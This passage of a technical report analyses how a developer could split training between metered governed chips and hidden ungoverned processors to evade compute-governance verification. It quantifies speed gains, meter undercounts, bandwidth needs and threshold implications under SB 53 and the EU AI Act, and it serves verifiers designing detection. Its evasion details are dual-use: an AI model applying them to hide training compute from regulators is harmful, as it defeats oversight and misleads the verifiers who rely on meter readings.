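The limit of 1.5 assumes that governed compute is free and available in any quantity. An evader who has already paid for the governed chips may think even a small gain is worth having, but using them for a hidden run could displace other work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects companies whose training is restricted to use the freed compute to serve existing models for revenue, or to do safety research. The evader in the first worked case needs only 2.5% of the fleet, so losing some of that work is unlikely to deter anyone, and the risk of detection is a better deterrent.

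A 50% gain matters more when a training run would be too slow without it. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months, although 100 days is more typical. They consider a verification scheme effectively safe if it makes evaders take at least three years to train a model, because the state of the art will have advanced by then.

If the governed fleet could openly complete a run in 100 days, an evader with 5% of the fleet's capacity would need 2,000 days on ungoverned processors alone and 1,333 with the split. The split saves almost two years, but the run still takes more than three and a half. With 1% of the capacity, the times are about 27 years and 18 years. To finish within 18 months, an evader would need ungoverned capacity equal to about 18% of the governed fleet's without the split, or 12% with it. For a three-year run, the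 figures are 9% and 6%. Offloading changes whether an evader can meet a given deadline only if its capacity falls between the two figures for that deadline.

The split also cuts the number of chips a verifier has to find by about a third. Epoch AI estimates a run's compute by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and suggests a fraction of 30% for large language models. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training, so it would perform about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP in 18 months. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 7,000 H100s, or 4,700 with the split, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 700, or 470 with the split. A verifier who can reliably find 470 undeclared accelerators therefore has little reason to worry about offloading at the smaller scale, but one who can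 find only clusters of several thousand would miss the smaller run even without the split.

Algorithmic progress moves this threshold faster than offloading does. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a 1.5-fold gain equals about four and a half months of progress, and the evader gets it only once. If a verifier's limit has less than half a year's margin, the verifier will soon have to revise it anyway.

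A recent disclosure makes the small runs more important. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The next day, the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they require 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier's main problem will be the 700 hidden chips that suffice without any offloading.

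### What a meter on governed chips would read

Offloading can also cause a verifier to underestimate total compute. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and secure meters record the work of every governed chip. If an evader runs all the backward passes elsewhere, the meters record only the forward passes, or a third of the total. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could then produce a reading of only 10²⁶. A cautious verifier would multiply the reading by three, which means investigating any unexplained forward-pass workload above 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

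For LoRA, the meters would record half of the run, so the correction factor would be two. In general the factor is 1/(1 − q), so the kinds of training that offer an evader a larger gain need a smaller correction. Using a factor of three for every run would be enough for all the cases in the table of training types above.

An evader could push the reading below a third by also running some forward passes on the ungoverned processors, but would lose speed. If the governed chips perform a fraction m of the run's FLOP, the gain is 1/(1 − m), which is 1.5 when m is a third and 1.2 when m is a sixth. When m is zero, the whole run is hidden and no multiplier can correct the reading. Tripling the reading therefore accounts for evaders who take the full gain, but it cannot replace a search for undeclared hardware.

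The correction can be much smaller if the verifier knows something about the evader's ungoverned hardware. A run's total compute cannot exceed the metered FLOP plus the most FLOP the ungoverned processors could have performed in the same period. For a governed reading of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to come from a run of 10²⁶, other processors must have performed 6.7 × 10²⁵. Over 100 days, and at the same 30% of peak speed, that would take about 26,000 H100s. A verifier who is confident that the evader has no such cluster can rule out a run of that size and use a lower multiplier.

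The multiplier would cause many false alarms if the verifier applied it to all inference. Serving a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a popular service would pass 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 240 trillion tokens. The multiplier makes sense only for forward passes that the verifier cannot match to a permitted model.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers flag any single job above 10²⁴ FLOP as potential training when the legal threshold is 10²⁶. That margin of 100 is meant to catch large runs that a customer has broken into smaller jobs, and it easily covers the factor of three gained by offloading the backward pass. The provider then adds up a customer's related jobs and compares the sum with the legal threshold. A run with its backward pass offloaded could escape this second check, because only a third of its FLOP would appear in the sum. Seferis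 and Fist reason that disguising a workload can add activity but never reduce the compute it needs, which is true of the whole run but not of the part the provider sees. Lowering the threshold for the sum to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would close the gap.

The method also limits speed, so that training a frontier model in less than three or four years would trigger a flag. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over three years averages about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If the governed chips do only the forward passes, they average about a third of that, 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the speed limit would also have to be cut to a third.

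### The thresholds now in force

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a 10²⁶ threshold. It has applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Crossing the threshold is legal, but it brings duties such as publishing a transparency report, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face further obligations. Moving backward passes to other processors would not change a model's legal status, because the definition counts all training compute, wherever it is. It would only mislead a regulator who relied on meters, which the act does not require.

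New York will follow on January 1, 2027, when the final RAISE Act takes effect (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators replaced the bill's own definition of covered models with California's. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

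The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission began enforcing the act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, including those that may pose systemic risk, on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A verifier who metered only governed chips would apply the factor of three and start asking questions at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

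American thresholds may move in the same direction. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that US rules cover large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that a fixed threshold encourages companies to stay just below it. Under a metered version of the California rule, a company that offloaded its backward passes could appear to stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP while training with almost three times as much.

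California could address this when it reviews the definitions in SB 53. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. One criterion is whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. If the state uses chip meters for this, it will need to specify how to count forward passes whose backward passes may have run elsewhere.

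## How activation recomputation reduces the gain

The limit of 1.5 assumes that the ungoverned processors have every activation they need for the backward pass. In ordinary training, the chip that runs the backward pass still holds the activations from the forward pass it just ran. In a split run, the activations are on the governed chips. The evader can send them to the ungoverned processors, which takes bandwidth, or have those processors recompute them, which takes FLOP and lowers the limit.

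The backward pass needs the inputs to the linear layers to compute the weight gradients. It also needs the inputs to the simpler operations between those layers, because the slope of each operation depends on its input. Storage is harder because the forward pass produces the first layer's activations first but the backward pass uses them last, so some processor has to hold them in the meantime.

### Trading computation for memory

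Developers already recompute activations in ordinary training to save memory. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) adapted the idea from older work on computing derivatives automatically, where it is called gradient checkpointing. Their method divides the network into segments and keeps only the input to each segment during the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the chip reruns that segment's forward pass from the saved input and then computes the gradients.

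Splitting a network of 100 equal layers into ten segments of ten requires storing ten segment inputs and the activations of ten layers, instead of the activations of all 100. With this method, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, but training needs one extra forward pass. Chen and colleagues cut the memory requirement of a 1,000-layer image-recognition network from 48 gigabytes to 7.

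*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes full recomputation as doubling the time of the forward pass. Since the forward pass is a third of a training step's FLOP, full recomputation increases the total by about a third.

Selective recomputation repeats only the operations that produce a lot of data for little arithmetic. Chen and colleagues suggested keeping the results of operations that take a lot of compute and dropping those of the less demanding ones that follow. In transformers the main target is attention, and Korthikanti and colleagues discard its intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass.

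Most developers now get much of this saving from the attention software. The attention scores form a table with a row and a column for every token, so its size grows with the square of the sequence length. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to process the table in small blocks without storing it whole. The backward pass then recomputes the scores from the queries and keys. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, counts two matrix multiplications in attention's forward pass and five in its backward pass. Four of the five compute gradients and the fifth recomputes the scores, so the backward pass through attention takes 2.5 times as much compute as the forward pass instead of twice as much. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), on models of single-cell biology, also divides the 2.5 into 2.0 for gradients and 0.5 for recomputation. The version for Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in *Hardware-Aware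 FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) still recomputes the scores, but from saved 4-bit numbers.

### The limit with recomputation

Let r be the recomputed fraction, the part of one forward pass that the ungoverned processors must repeat. If the forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and the backward pass takes 2, the ungoverned processors perform 2 + r units on each batch in a split run. Alone they would perform 3. The gain therefore cannot exceed

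3 / (2 + r)

The limit is 1.5 when r is 0, 1.2 when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1. In the last case the governed chips provide no gain, because the ungoverned processors do as much work as they would without them. In the 1/q rule, recomputation raises q from 2/3 to (2 + r)/3.

Selective recomputation hardly changes the limit. For GPT-3, repeating attention's two forward multiplications takes 2.7% of the FLOP of one forward pass, so r is 0.027 and the limit is 1.48. FlashAttention repeats only one of these multiplications, which halves r.

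Korthikanti and colleagues give the same 2.7% as an increase in the total FLOP of training, which would make r about 0.08 and the limit 1.44. Their figure appears to be three times too high. Their appendix counts 4Bs²h FLOP per layer for the repeated operations, as in the transformer table above, but their formula for the total adds 12Bs²h, which is the FLOP for attention's forward and backward passes together. Adding 4Bs²h instead gives an increase of 0.9%. The difference matters little to a verifier because the limit is close to 1.5 with either figure.

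Recomputation also makes meter readings harder to interpret. Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish model FLOPs, the operations in one forward and one backward pass, from hardware FLOPs, which also count repeated operations. The 6ND rule estimates model FLOPs. If the governed chips run every forward pass, their meters record a third of the model FLOPs, however much the ungoverned processors recompute. If those processors repeat a fraction r of the forward pass, the meters record 1/(3 + r) of the hardware FLOPs, or a quarter under full recomputation. A verifier enforcing a rule about hardware FLOPs would therefore have to multiply the reading by up to four, instead of by three as for model FLOPs.

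### What the ungoverned processors would do alone

The formula compares the split with processors that store all their activations when they train alone, but many ungoverned processors lack the memory to do this. An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes software for training language models on gaming cards, including a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 16-gigabyte card. When memory is tightest, the software keeps one set of values per transformer layer and recomputes the rest.

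Processors in this position perform 4 units on each batch when they train alone: 1 for the forward pass, 1 for the recomputation and 2 for the backward pass. If r₀ is the fraction they would recompute alone, the limit becomes

(3 + r₀) / (2 + r)

If the governed chips run the forward passes and send each layer's input to the ungoverned processors, those processors still have to recompute the activations inside each layer, but they skip the first forward pass. They perform 3 units of compute instead of 4, so the gain is 4/3, or about 1.33. Full recomputation on the ungoverned processors therefore removes the whole gain only if they could have trained alone without recomputing.

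This result depends on the governed chips sending the layer inputs. If they send only the tokens, the ungoverned processors must run the complete forward pass to find the layer inputs, then recompute each layer and run the backward pass. That again takes 4 units, so the gain is 1. The gain is also 1 for processors with plenty of memory, which would perform 3 units with or without the split.

Receiving layer inputs raises the gain slightly above these round numbers. The last matrix multiplication in a layer only produces the next layer's input, which the processors have already received, so they can skip it. In GPT-3 that multiplication accounts for about 32% of a layer's forward FLOP, so skipping it lowers r from 1 to 0.68. The gain rises from 1 to 1.12 for processors that could have stored their activations. It rises only from 1.33 to 1.37 for those that would have recomputed anyway, because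 they can also skip that multiplication when they train alone.

The formula also allows a gain above 1.5. If processors with too little memory to store the activations received each one when they needed it, they would perform 2 units instead of 4, and the gain would be 2. The governed chips would have to hold the activations and send them layer by layer. The limit of 1.5 therefore also assumes that the ungoverned processors can store their own activations.

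An evader with good equipment would usually meet that condition. A processor that can receive activations quickly from another machine can normally also store its own activations in its host computer's memory and fetch them back. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this as an alternative to recomputing them. It makes training on that processor alone faster, which brings the gain back towards 1.5. The gain of 2 applies to an evader with fast links to the governed chips but little memory of its own. A verifier who knows nothing about the hidden hardware should still use 2 as the ceiling for full training.

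The baseline also matters for FlashAttention, especially with long sequences. Language models can skip about half of attention's FLOP, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Even then, attention takes about 73% of the forward pass in a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and sequences of 131,072 tokens, and recomputing the attention scores gives an r of 0.36. The ungoverned processors would use FlashAttention when training alone too, so r₀ is also 0.36 and the limit is 1.42, rather than the 1.27 given by the first formula.

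### How much data the activations contain

Sending activations in place of recomputing them requires a fast link. Korthikanti and colleagues estimate the activations of one transformer layer, in bytes, as

sbh(34 + 5as/h)

where s is the sequence length, b the microbatch size (B in the FLOP counts above), h the hidden size and a the number of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that a layer runs side by side. They assume two bytes for most values. The feed-forward block accounts for 19 of the 34, the parts of attention that grow only in proportion to sequence length for 11, and the two normalisation steps, which rescale each token's values, for 4. The term 5as/h covers the tables of attention scores at various stages.

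GPT-3 has 96 heads, 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 5as/h is 80. Dividing each layer's activation memory by the number of tokens, sb, gives 12,288 × (34 + 80) bytes, or 1.4 megabytes, per token. That comes to about 134 megabytes per token over all 96 layers. Selective recomputation removes the 80 and reduces the total to 40 megabytes. Keeping only the layer inputs takes two bytes for each of the 12,288 values in each layer, or 2.4 megabytes per token over all layers, while the token itself fits in two bytes.

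The forward pass takes about 350 billion FLOP per token. An A100, the chip that Korthikanti and colleagues used, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At half that rate, a governed A100 would complete forward passes for about 446 tokens a second. At 40 megabytes per token, it would have to send out 18 gigabytes a second. An ungoverned processor of the same speed does twice as much work per token, so it would have to receive about 9 gigabytes a second.

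The table shows the data, the recomputation and the highest gain for each choice, assuming that the ungoverned processors also run at 156 trillion FLOP/s. That speed is close to an RTX 4090's peak, which Schultheis and Alistarh list as 165 trillion.

| Governed chips send | Data per token | Ungoverned processors recompute | r | Gain over processors that store activations alone | Gain over processors that recompute fully alone | Data received per processor |
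|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 134 MB | Nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 30 GB/s |
| All except attention's intermediate results | 40 MB | Attention | 0.027 | 1.48 | 1.97 | 8.8 GB/s |
| Layer inputs | 2.4 MB | Every layer | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.35 GB/s |
| Tokens only | 2 bytes | The whole forward pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 bytes/s |

In the last row, processors that recompute fully alone also repeat each layer a second time, which is why they gain nothing.

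A modern data centre can carry the traffic in the second row, but with little room left for the traffic that training normally needs between chips. Each server in the cluster that Korthikanti and colleagues used has eight GPUs and eight network adapters of 200 gigabits a second, which gives each GPU 25 gigabytes a second. Sending 18 gigabytes a second would use 72% of that. For a batch of 4 million tokens, the activations total 160 terabytes per step, compared with 350 gigabytes for the new weights sent in the other direction.

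Links between sites are usually much slower than the required 8.8 gigabytes a second for each processor. An evader with a slow link can send activations for only some of the tokens and have the ungoverned processors run the forward passes for the rest. The part of the gain above 1 is then proportional to the link's speed. At a tenth of the required speed, the gain is 1.05. With an ordinary internet connection of one gigabit a second for each processor, it is 1.007, and transfer delays could easily cancel it.

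Slow links offer less protection in the third row. The same one-gigabit connection would give memory-starved processors a gain of about 1.12 out of a possible 1.33. The 2.4 megabytes could also shrink. Kundu and colleagues give the memory for full recomputation with N saved inputs in a network of L layers as

N × Aᵢₙ + (L/N) × (Aₜₒₜ − Aᵢₙ)

where Aᵢₙ is the size of one layer's input and Aₜₒₜ the size of all its activations. With an input saved every eighth layer, GPT-3 would need only 0.3 megabytes of layer inputs per token. The ungoverned processors would then need room for the activations of eight layers at once, or about 11 megabytes per token, and processors that are short of memory may not have it.

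A processor can avoid repeating the linear layers with less than 40 megabytes per token. Of the 34 bytes in the formula, 14 belong to results that it can rebuild with very little computation, such as the output of a normalisation step or of the activation function in the feed-forward block. Schultheis and Alistarh's software offers this as its mildest recomputation setting. It leaves 20 bytes, or about 24 megabytes per token for GPT-3, with almost no increase in r. Each ungoverned processor would still have to receive about 5 gigabytes a second.

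### Compressed activations

Compression reduces the amount of activation data to send without raising r. The simplest method, storing each value in 8 bits instead of 16, would halve the traffic if every activation could be stored this way. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, NVIDIA found that 8-bit training saved 16 of the 131 gigabytes of activations on each GPU, because only about 32 gigabytes were linear-layer inputs suited to the format.

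*AGoQ* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went further by storing most activations in about 4 bits and recomputing some that take little compute to reproduce. Measured in units of two bytes per hidden value for each token, the activations of one layer of a Llama-type model take 28 units in ordinary 16-bit training, 16.5 with an earlier 8-bit method called COAT, and 7.75 with AGoQ. Attention accounts for 5 of the 7.75 because Lin and colleagues left it uncompressed after finding that errors there affected the gradients much more than errors elsewhere.

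If an evader could cut GPT-3's 40 megabytes by the same factor of 3.6, each ungoverned processor would need to receive about 2.4 gigabytes a second instead of 8.8. That factor probably overstates the saving, because it includes values that GPT-3's layers do not have. The effect on the finished model is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 2 billion tokens each and found that the loss stayed close to that of ordinary training, but a frontier run uses thousands of times as many tokens.

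Lossless compression, which recovers every value exactly, avoids this risk but saves less. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a lossless format that reduced memory per token by about 30% in two models, with at most 1% overhead. The format saves memory on activations that are exactly zero, so it only works for models built with functions that produce many zeros.

The largest reductions come from work on training over slow connections, but they apply to different activations. When developers split a model's layers between sites, each site runs both passes for its own layers and sends only the values at the boundary. *ResBM* (2026), from the company Macrocosmos AI, cites earlier work that compressed these boundary values up to 100-fold with little or no reported harm. In longer tests, the company's researchers found a measurable increase in loss with every method they tried,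 including their own. Compression like this could shrink the layer inputs in the third row of the table, which already require the least data transfer. It would not supply the activations inside each layer, so it could not raise the gain from 1.33 to 2.

Compression also loses much of its value when a processor recomputes whole layers. Schultheis and Alistarh found that 8-bit training then saved no activation memory on gaming cards, because the software had already discarded the activations that would have been compressed. The conversions even needed extra memory. So compression mainly helps an evader approach the limit of 1.5 over a slower link, without changing the limit.

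### Smaller models and mixtures of experts

GPT-3 is a favourable case for sending activations because its hidden size, h, is large. A layer's forward FLOP per token grow with the square of the hidden size, at about 24h², while its activations under selective recomputation grow linearly, at 34h bytes. Each byte sent therefore saves about 0.7h FLOP, which is about 8,700 for GPT-3 and 2,900 for a model with a hidden size of 4,096. With the smaller model, a governed A100 at half its peak would have to send 54 gigabytes a second instead of 18. An ungoverned processor would have to receive 27 gigabytes a second, more than the whole network capacity per GPU in the cluster that Korthikanti and colleagues used.

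Mixture-of-experts models tend to have the same problem, since they do little computation per token for their total size. They can also produce more activations, because each token goes to several experts and each expert needs a copy. DeepSeek-V3 sends every token to eight of 256 experts. In the 256-GPU configuration that NVIDIA analysed, its activations took up 131 of the 199.5 gigabytes that training needed on each GPU, well over the 80 gigabytes an H100 has.

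Better software can remove much of the extra volume. *SonicMoE* (2025) presents a method that reduces a mixture-of-experts model's activations to the size of those in a dense model with the same number of active parameters, without repeating any matrix multiplications. Even then, the hidden size determines how much computation each byte saves. For DeepSeek-V3's hidden size of 7,168, the dense-model formula gives about 31 gigabytes a second from each governed A100.

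Full recomputation is less attractive for these models as well, because repeating the experts' work means sending the tokens between GPUs again, which NVIDIA says raises the overhead above the usual third. NVIDIA's approach recomputes only a few operations, which saves 42 gigabytes per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 and adds less than 5% to the compute. On the ungoverned side, an increase of 5% would correspond to an r of 0.15 and a limit of 1.40. An evader training a mixture-of-experts model could therefore keep most of the theoretical gain, but would need a faster link per unit of computation than for GPT-3.

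## Measured timings and experiments with offloading to host processors

The limits so far count FLOP, but an evader wants to save time, and the two can differ. If the ungoverned processors take time F for a forward pass and time B for a backward pass, taking the forward passes off them raises their speed by a factor of at most

(F + B) / B

This is the 1/q rule with time in place of FLOP. It gives 1.5 when the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, and more when that ratio is lower. The result depends only on the ungoverned processors' timings, provided the governed chips and the links between the two sides can keep up.

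### One layer on eight A100s

Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model spread over eight A100s. They used a single layer so that every activation would fit in memory. The forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9. Full recomputation lengthened the backward pass to 19.5 milliseconds, and selective recomputation to 13.2.

The backward pass therefore took only 1.55 times as long as the forward pass, although it performs twice as many FLOP. The main reason is probably that the GPUs can overlap communication with computation in the backward pass. Each of the eight GPUs holds a slice of the layer's weights, and the GPUs have to add up their partial results twice in each pass. They wait for these sums in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they can compute weight gradients in the meantime, since nothing else in the pass depends on those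 gradients. Korthikanti and colleagues say this overlap is why full recomputation added 39% to the layer's time instead of the expected 33%.

If the backward pass hid all of its communication, the forward pass's arithmetic would take half as long as the 11.9-millisecond backward pass, or about 6 milliseconds. The remaining 1.7 or so of the forward pass's 7.7 milliseconds would go to waiting and other overheads. By the FLOP count for a layer of this size, the GPUs ran at 41% of their peak speed in the forward pass and 53% in the backward pass.

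The table converts these timings into gains and compares them with the gains from counting FLOP.

| Ungoverned processors' task in the split | Time per layer alone | Time per layer with the split | Gain from timings | Gain from FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass with stored activations | 19.6 ms | 11.9 ms | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| Backward pass with selective recomputation | 19.6 ms | 13.2 ms | 1.48 | 1.46 |
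| Backward pass with full recomputation | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms | 1.01 | 1 |
| The same, for processors that would also recompute fully alone | 27.2 ms | 19.5 ms | 1.39 | 1.33 |

The first row exceeds the limit of 1.5 because these processors are slower at forward passes than expected from their FLOP. The difference has little practical effect. An evader would need ungoverned capacity equal to 11% of the governed fleet's, instead of 12%, to finish in 18 months a run that the fleet could complete in 100 days. The rule of multiplying meter readings by three doesn't change, because the meters count FLOP.

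Selective recomputation removes most of the excess. For this model it repeats about 5% of the forward pass's FLOP but took 1.3 milliseconds, or 17% of the forward pass's time. The repeated steps include operations such as dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. These operations need very little arithmetic but must read and write large tables of attention scores.

Better software also lowers the gain, because it makes the ungoverned processors faster on their own. When Korthikanti and colleagues divided the normalisation and dropout work among the GPUs as well, the forward pass fell to 7.2 milliseconds and the backward pass to 11.8 milliseconds, which gives a gain of 1.61. Larger models also seem to come closer to the FLOP limit. In models with 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters, full recomputation added 36% to the time per layer. Recomputation repeats the forward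 pass, so the forward pass probably took about 36% of the original time, which would make the gain 1.56.

### Timings on other hardware

Hobbhahn of Epoch AI measured FLOP in 13 image-recognition networks on a Tesla P100, an older Nvidia GPU. Linear and convolutional layers had the expected 2:1 ratio of backward to forward FLOP. Simpler operations, such as dropout and ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), had a ratio of 1:1, but they accounted for so few FLOP that the overall ratio was close to 2:1 for most networks.

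The simpler operations take up a much larger share of the time than of the FLOP. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (*Chopper*, 2025) traced the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Matrix multiplications outside attention took only about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. Idle gaps between operations were more prominent in the forward pass than in the backward pass, which tends to raise the gain from offloading. Attention had the opposite effect when each GPU processed one sequence at a time, because its backward pass was so poorly optimised for that case that it took longer than for two sequences.

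Running time may track FLOP even less closely on newer chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, while the units that handle other operations improved more slowly. Exponentials and memory traffic now limit the speed of attention on these chips. The benchmark in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) still counts 2.5 times as many FLOP for attention's backward pass as for its forward pass, but that ratio is no longer a good guide to how long each takes.

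For a whole layer, though, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass on a current chip. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's software for training mixture-of-experts models. On B300 GPUs, the latest Blackwell version, one layer took 10.3 milliseconds for the forward pass and 22 for the backward pass. These times give a gain of 1.47.

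Three papers on other subjects include useful timings. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), which is about choosing training examples, breaks down the time spent in training steps on a single A40 GPU. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) gives times for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on an H100, and *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) gives them for adapter training on a phone.

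| Source | Hardware and model | Forward pass | Backward pass | Ratio | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues | Eight A100s, one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model | 7.7 ms | 11.9 ms | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| *Dr. Post-Training* | A40, first setup | 78.7 ms | 155.2 ms | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| *Dr. Post-Training* | A40, second setup | 49.4 ms | 82.2 ms | 1.66 | 1.60 |
| *Dr. Post-Training* | A40, third setup | 134.0 ms | 278.5 ms | 2.08 | 1.48 |
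| Tao and colleagues | B300s, one mixture-of-experts layer | 10.3 ms | 22 ms | 2.14 | 1.47 |
| *Locking Pretrained Weights* | H100, 0.6-billion-parameter model | 27% of the step | 73% of the step, with the optimizer | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* | Phone, 3-billion-parameter model with adapters | 19–22% of the step | 78% of the step | About 4 | About 1.25 |

The optimizer accounts for part of the spread. In the A40 tests it took 10% to 17% of each step, although Adam needs almost none of the FLOP at normal batch sizes. Adam reads and writes several numbers for every weight, which takes a noticeable share of the time when batches are small. If the ungoverned processors ran the optimizer too, the gains in the three A40 rows would fall to 1.43, 1.45 and 1.37.

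The phone's result shows how much a processor's software matters. The training program froze the original weights and recomputed activations, so its backward pass repeated the forward pass once and computed one set of input gradients. This should have taken twice as long as the forward pass, which would allow a gain of 1.5, but it took about four times as long because the phone was slow at the matrix multiplications that produce input gradients. The researchers took these timings before they fixed the problem. An evader using hardware built for inference could run into similar problems and gain less than expected from the operation count.

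Model developers can also make the backward pass slow on purpose. *Locking Pretrained Weights* proposes altering a model before release so that it runs quickly but takes much longer to fine-tune. For the altered version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the backward pass and optimizer took 6.7 times as long as the forward pass, which would reduce the gain to 1.15. This protects only altered models, so it would not affect an evader who trains a new model from scratch.

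### Moving activations to host memory

All of these gains depend on the activations reaching the ungoverned processors in time. Nobody appears to have published a test of that transfer between governed and ungoverned machines, but developers have measured a shorter one, between a GPU and its host computer's memory.

PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* describes experiments from June 2026 with software that moves activations to host memory during the forward pass and brings them back for the backward pass. The software examines the whole training step in advance. It uses selective recomputation, then moves the largest remaining activations, up to a budget the user sets. It leaves the last layer's activations on the GPU because the backward pass needs them almost immediately. It starts bringing each offloaded activation back a set number of layers before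 the backward pass needs it.

The tests ran on eight H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Offloading a modest amount of data freed 10% of peak memory and reduced training speed by less than 1%, because the GPU kept computing during the transfers. Freeing 33% of peak memory with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, or 38% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reduced speed by about 20%. The computed results stayed bit-for-bit identical.

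This performance took careful engineering. Reserving host memory separately for each transfer caused most of an early slowdown of about 50%, and reusing the same memory at every step cut the slowdown to 22%. Transfers ran at about 350 gigabytes a second when the host memory was attached to the same part of the machine as the GPU, but at only 120 gigabytes a second when the data had to cross to another part.

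PyTorch's figure for the usable speed of the link is about 300 gigabytes a second, much more than other groups report for PCIe, the standard connection between GPUs and host computers. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists 128 gigabytes a second for fifth-generation PCIe, and Tao and colleagues measured 53 for each B300. The PyTorch figure may be a total for all eight GPUs, which would be about 38 each, or it may reflect an unusual machine. A verifier should not take it as typical of what a single GPU can send.

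In the PyTorch experiments, the host only stores the activations, which then return to the same GPU for the backward pass. An evader would have to send them to another machine, over a network that is usually slower than PCIe. The evader would also have to send every activation that the ungoverned processors don't recompute, whereas PyTorch's software can leave some on the GPU when the link is busy. Even at its most aggressive setting, the software moved only 273 of the 351 eligible blocks of data for the Qwen3 model, or 28.8 gigabytes.

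Tao and colleagues considered the same technique for their mixture-of-experts models and rejected it. Moving the activations without slowing training would have required 384 gigabytes a second, about seven times the bandwidth they measured. If a link between governed and ungoverned processors had the same shortfall, it could carry activations for only about a seventh of the tokens, and the gain would fall from 1.47 to about 1.06.

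They chose to recompute activations in their larger models. In a controlled comparison, recomputing every layer cut activation memory by nearly two thirds, peak memory by about a quarter, and training speed by about a fifth. PyTorch's software freed somewhat more memory with a similar loss of speed, though on different hardware and models.

PyTorch's results suggest that many ungoverned accelerators could keep some of their own activations in host memory. The gain for processors short of memory would then fall from its theoretical value of 2 towards 1.5.

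### Giving work to the host CPU

Every governed accelerator depends on an adjacent CPU for instructions and data. That CPU is an obvious place for the hidden half of a training run, since it has plenty of memory and a faster link to the accelerator than any remote machine would. Developers have divided training between the two for years to fit larger models onto fewer GPUs.

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) divides each training step between the GPU and the CPU. The work in the forward and backward passes grows with model size times batch size, because every token passes through the weights, while the optimizer's work grows only with model size. Because a CPU is orders of magnitude slower than a GPU, the paper concludes that any work that grows with batch size must stay on the GPU. It treats the two passes as a single block and gives the CPU only the optimizer and a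 few similar tasks.

This division also keeps transfers small. At each step, the GPU sends the CPU a two-byte gradient for every weight, and the CPU sends back a two-byte updated weight. Ren and colleagues showed that no other division could save more GPU memory without adding transfers or CPU work. This one cuts the GPU memory needed for weights, gradients and optimizer data from 16 bytes per weight to 2. They could train a model with 13 billion parameters on a single V100 GPU, compared with 1.4 billion without offloading.

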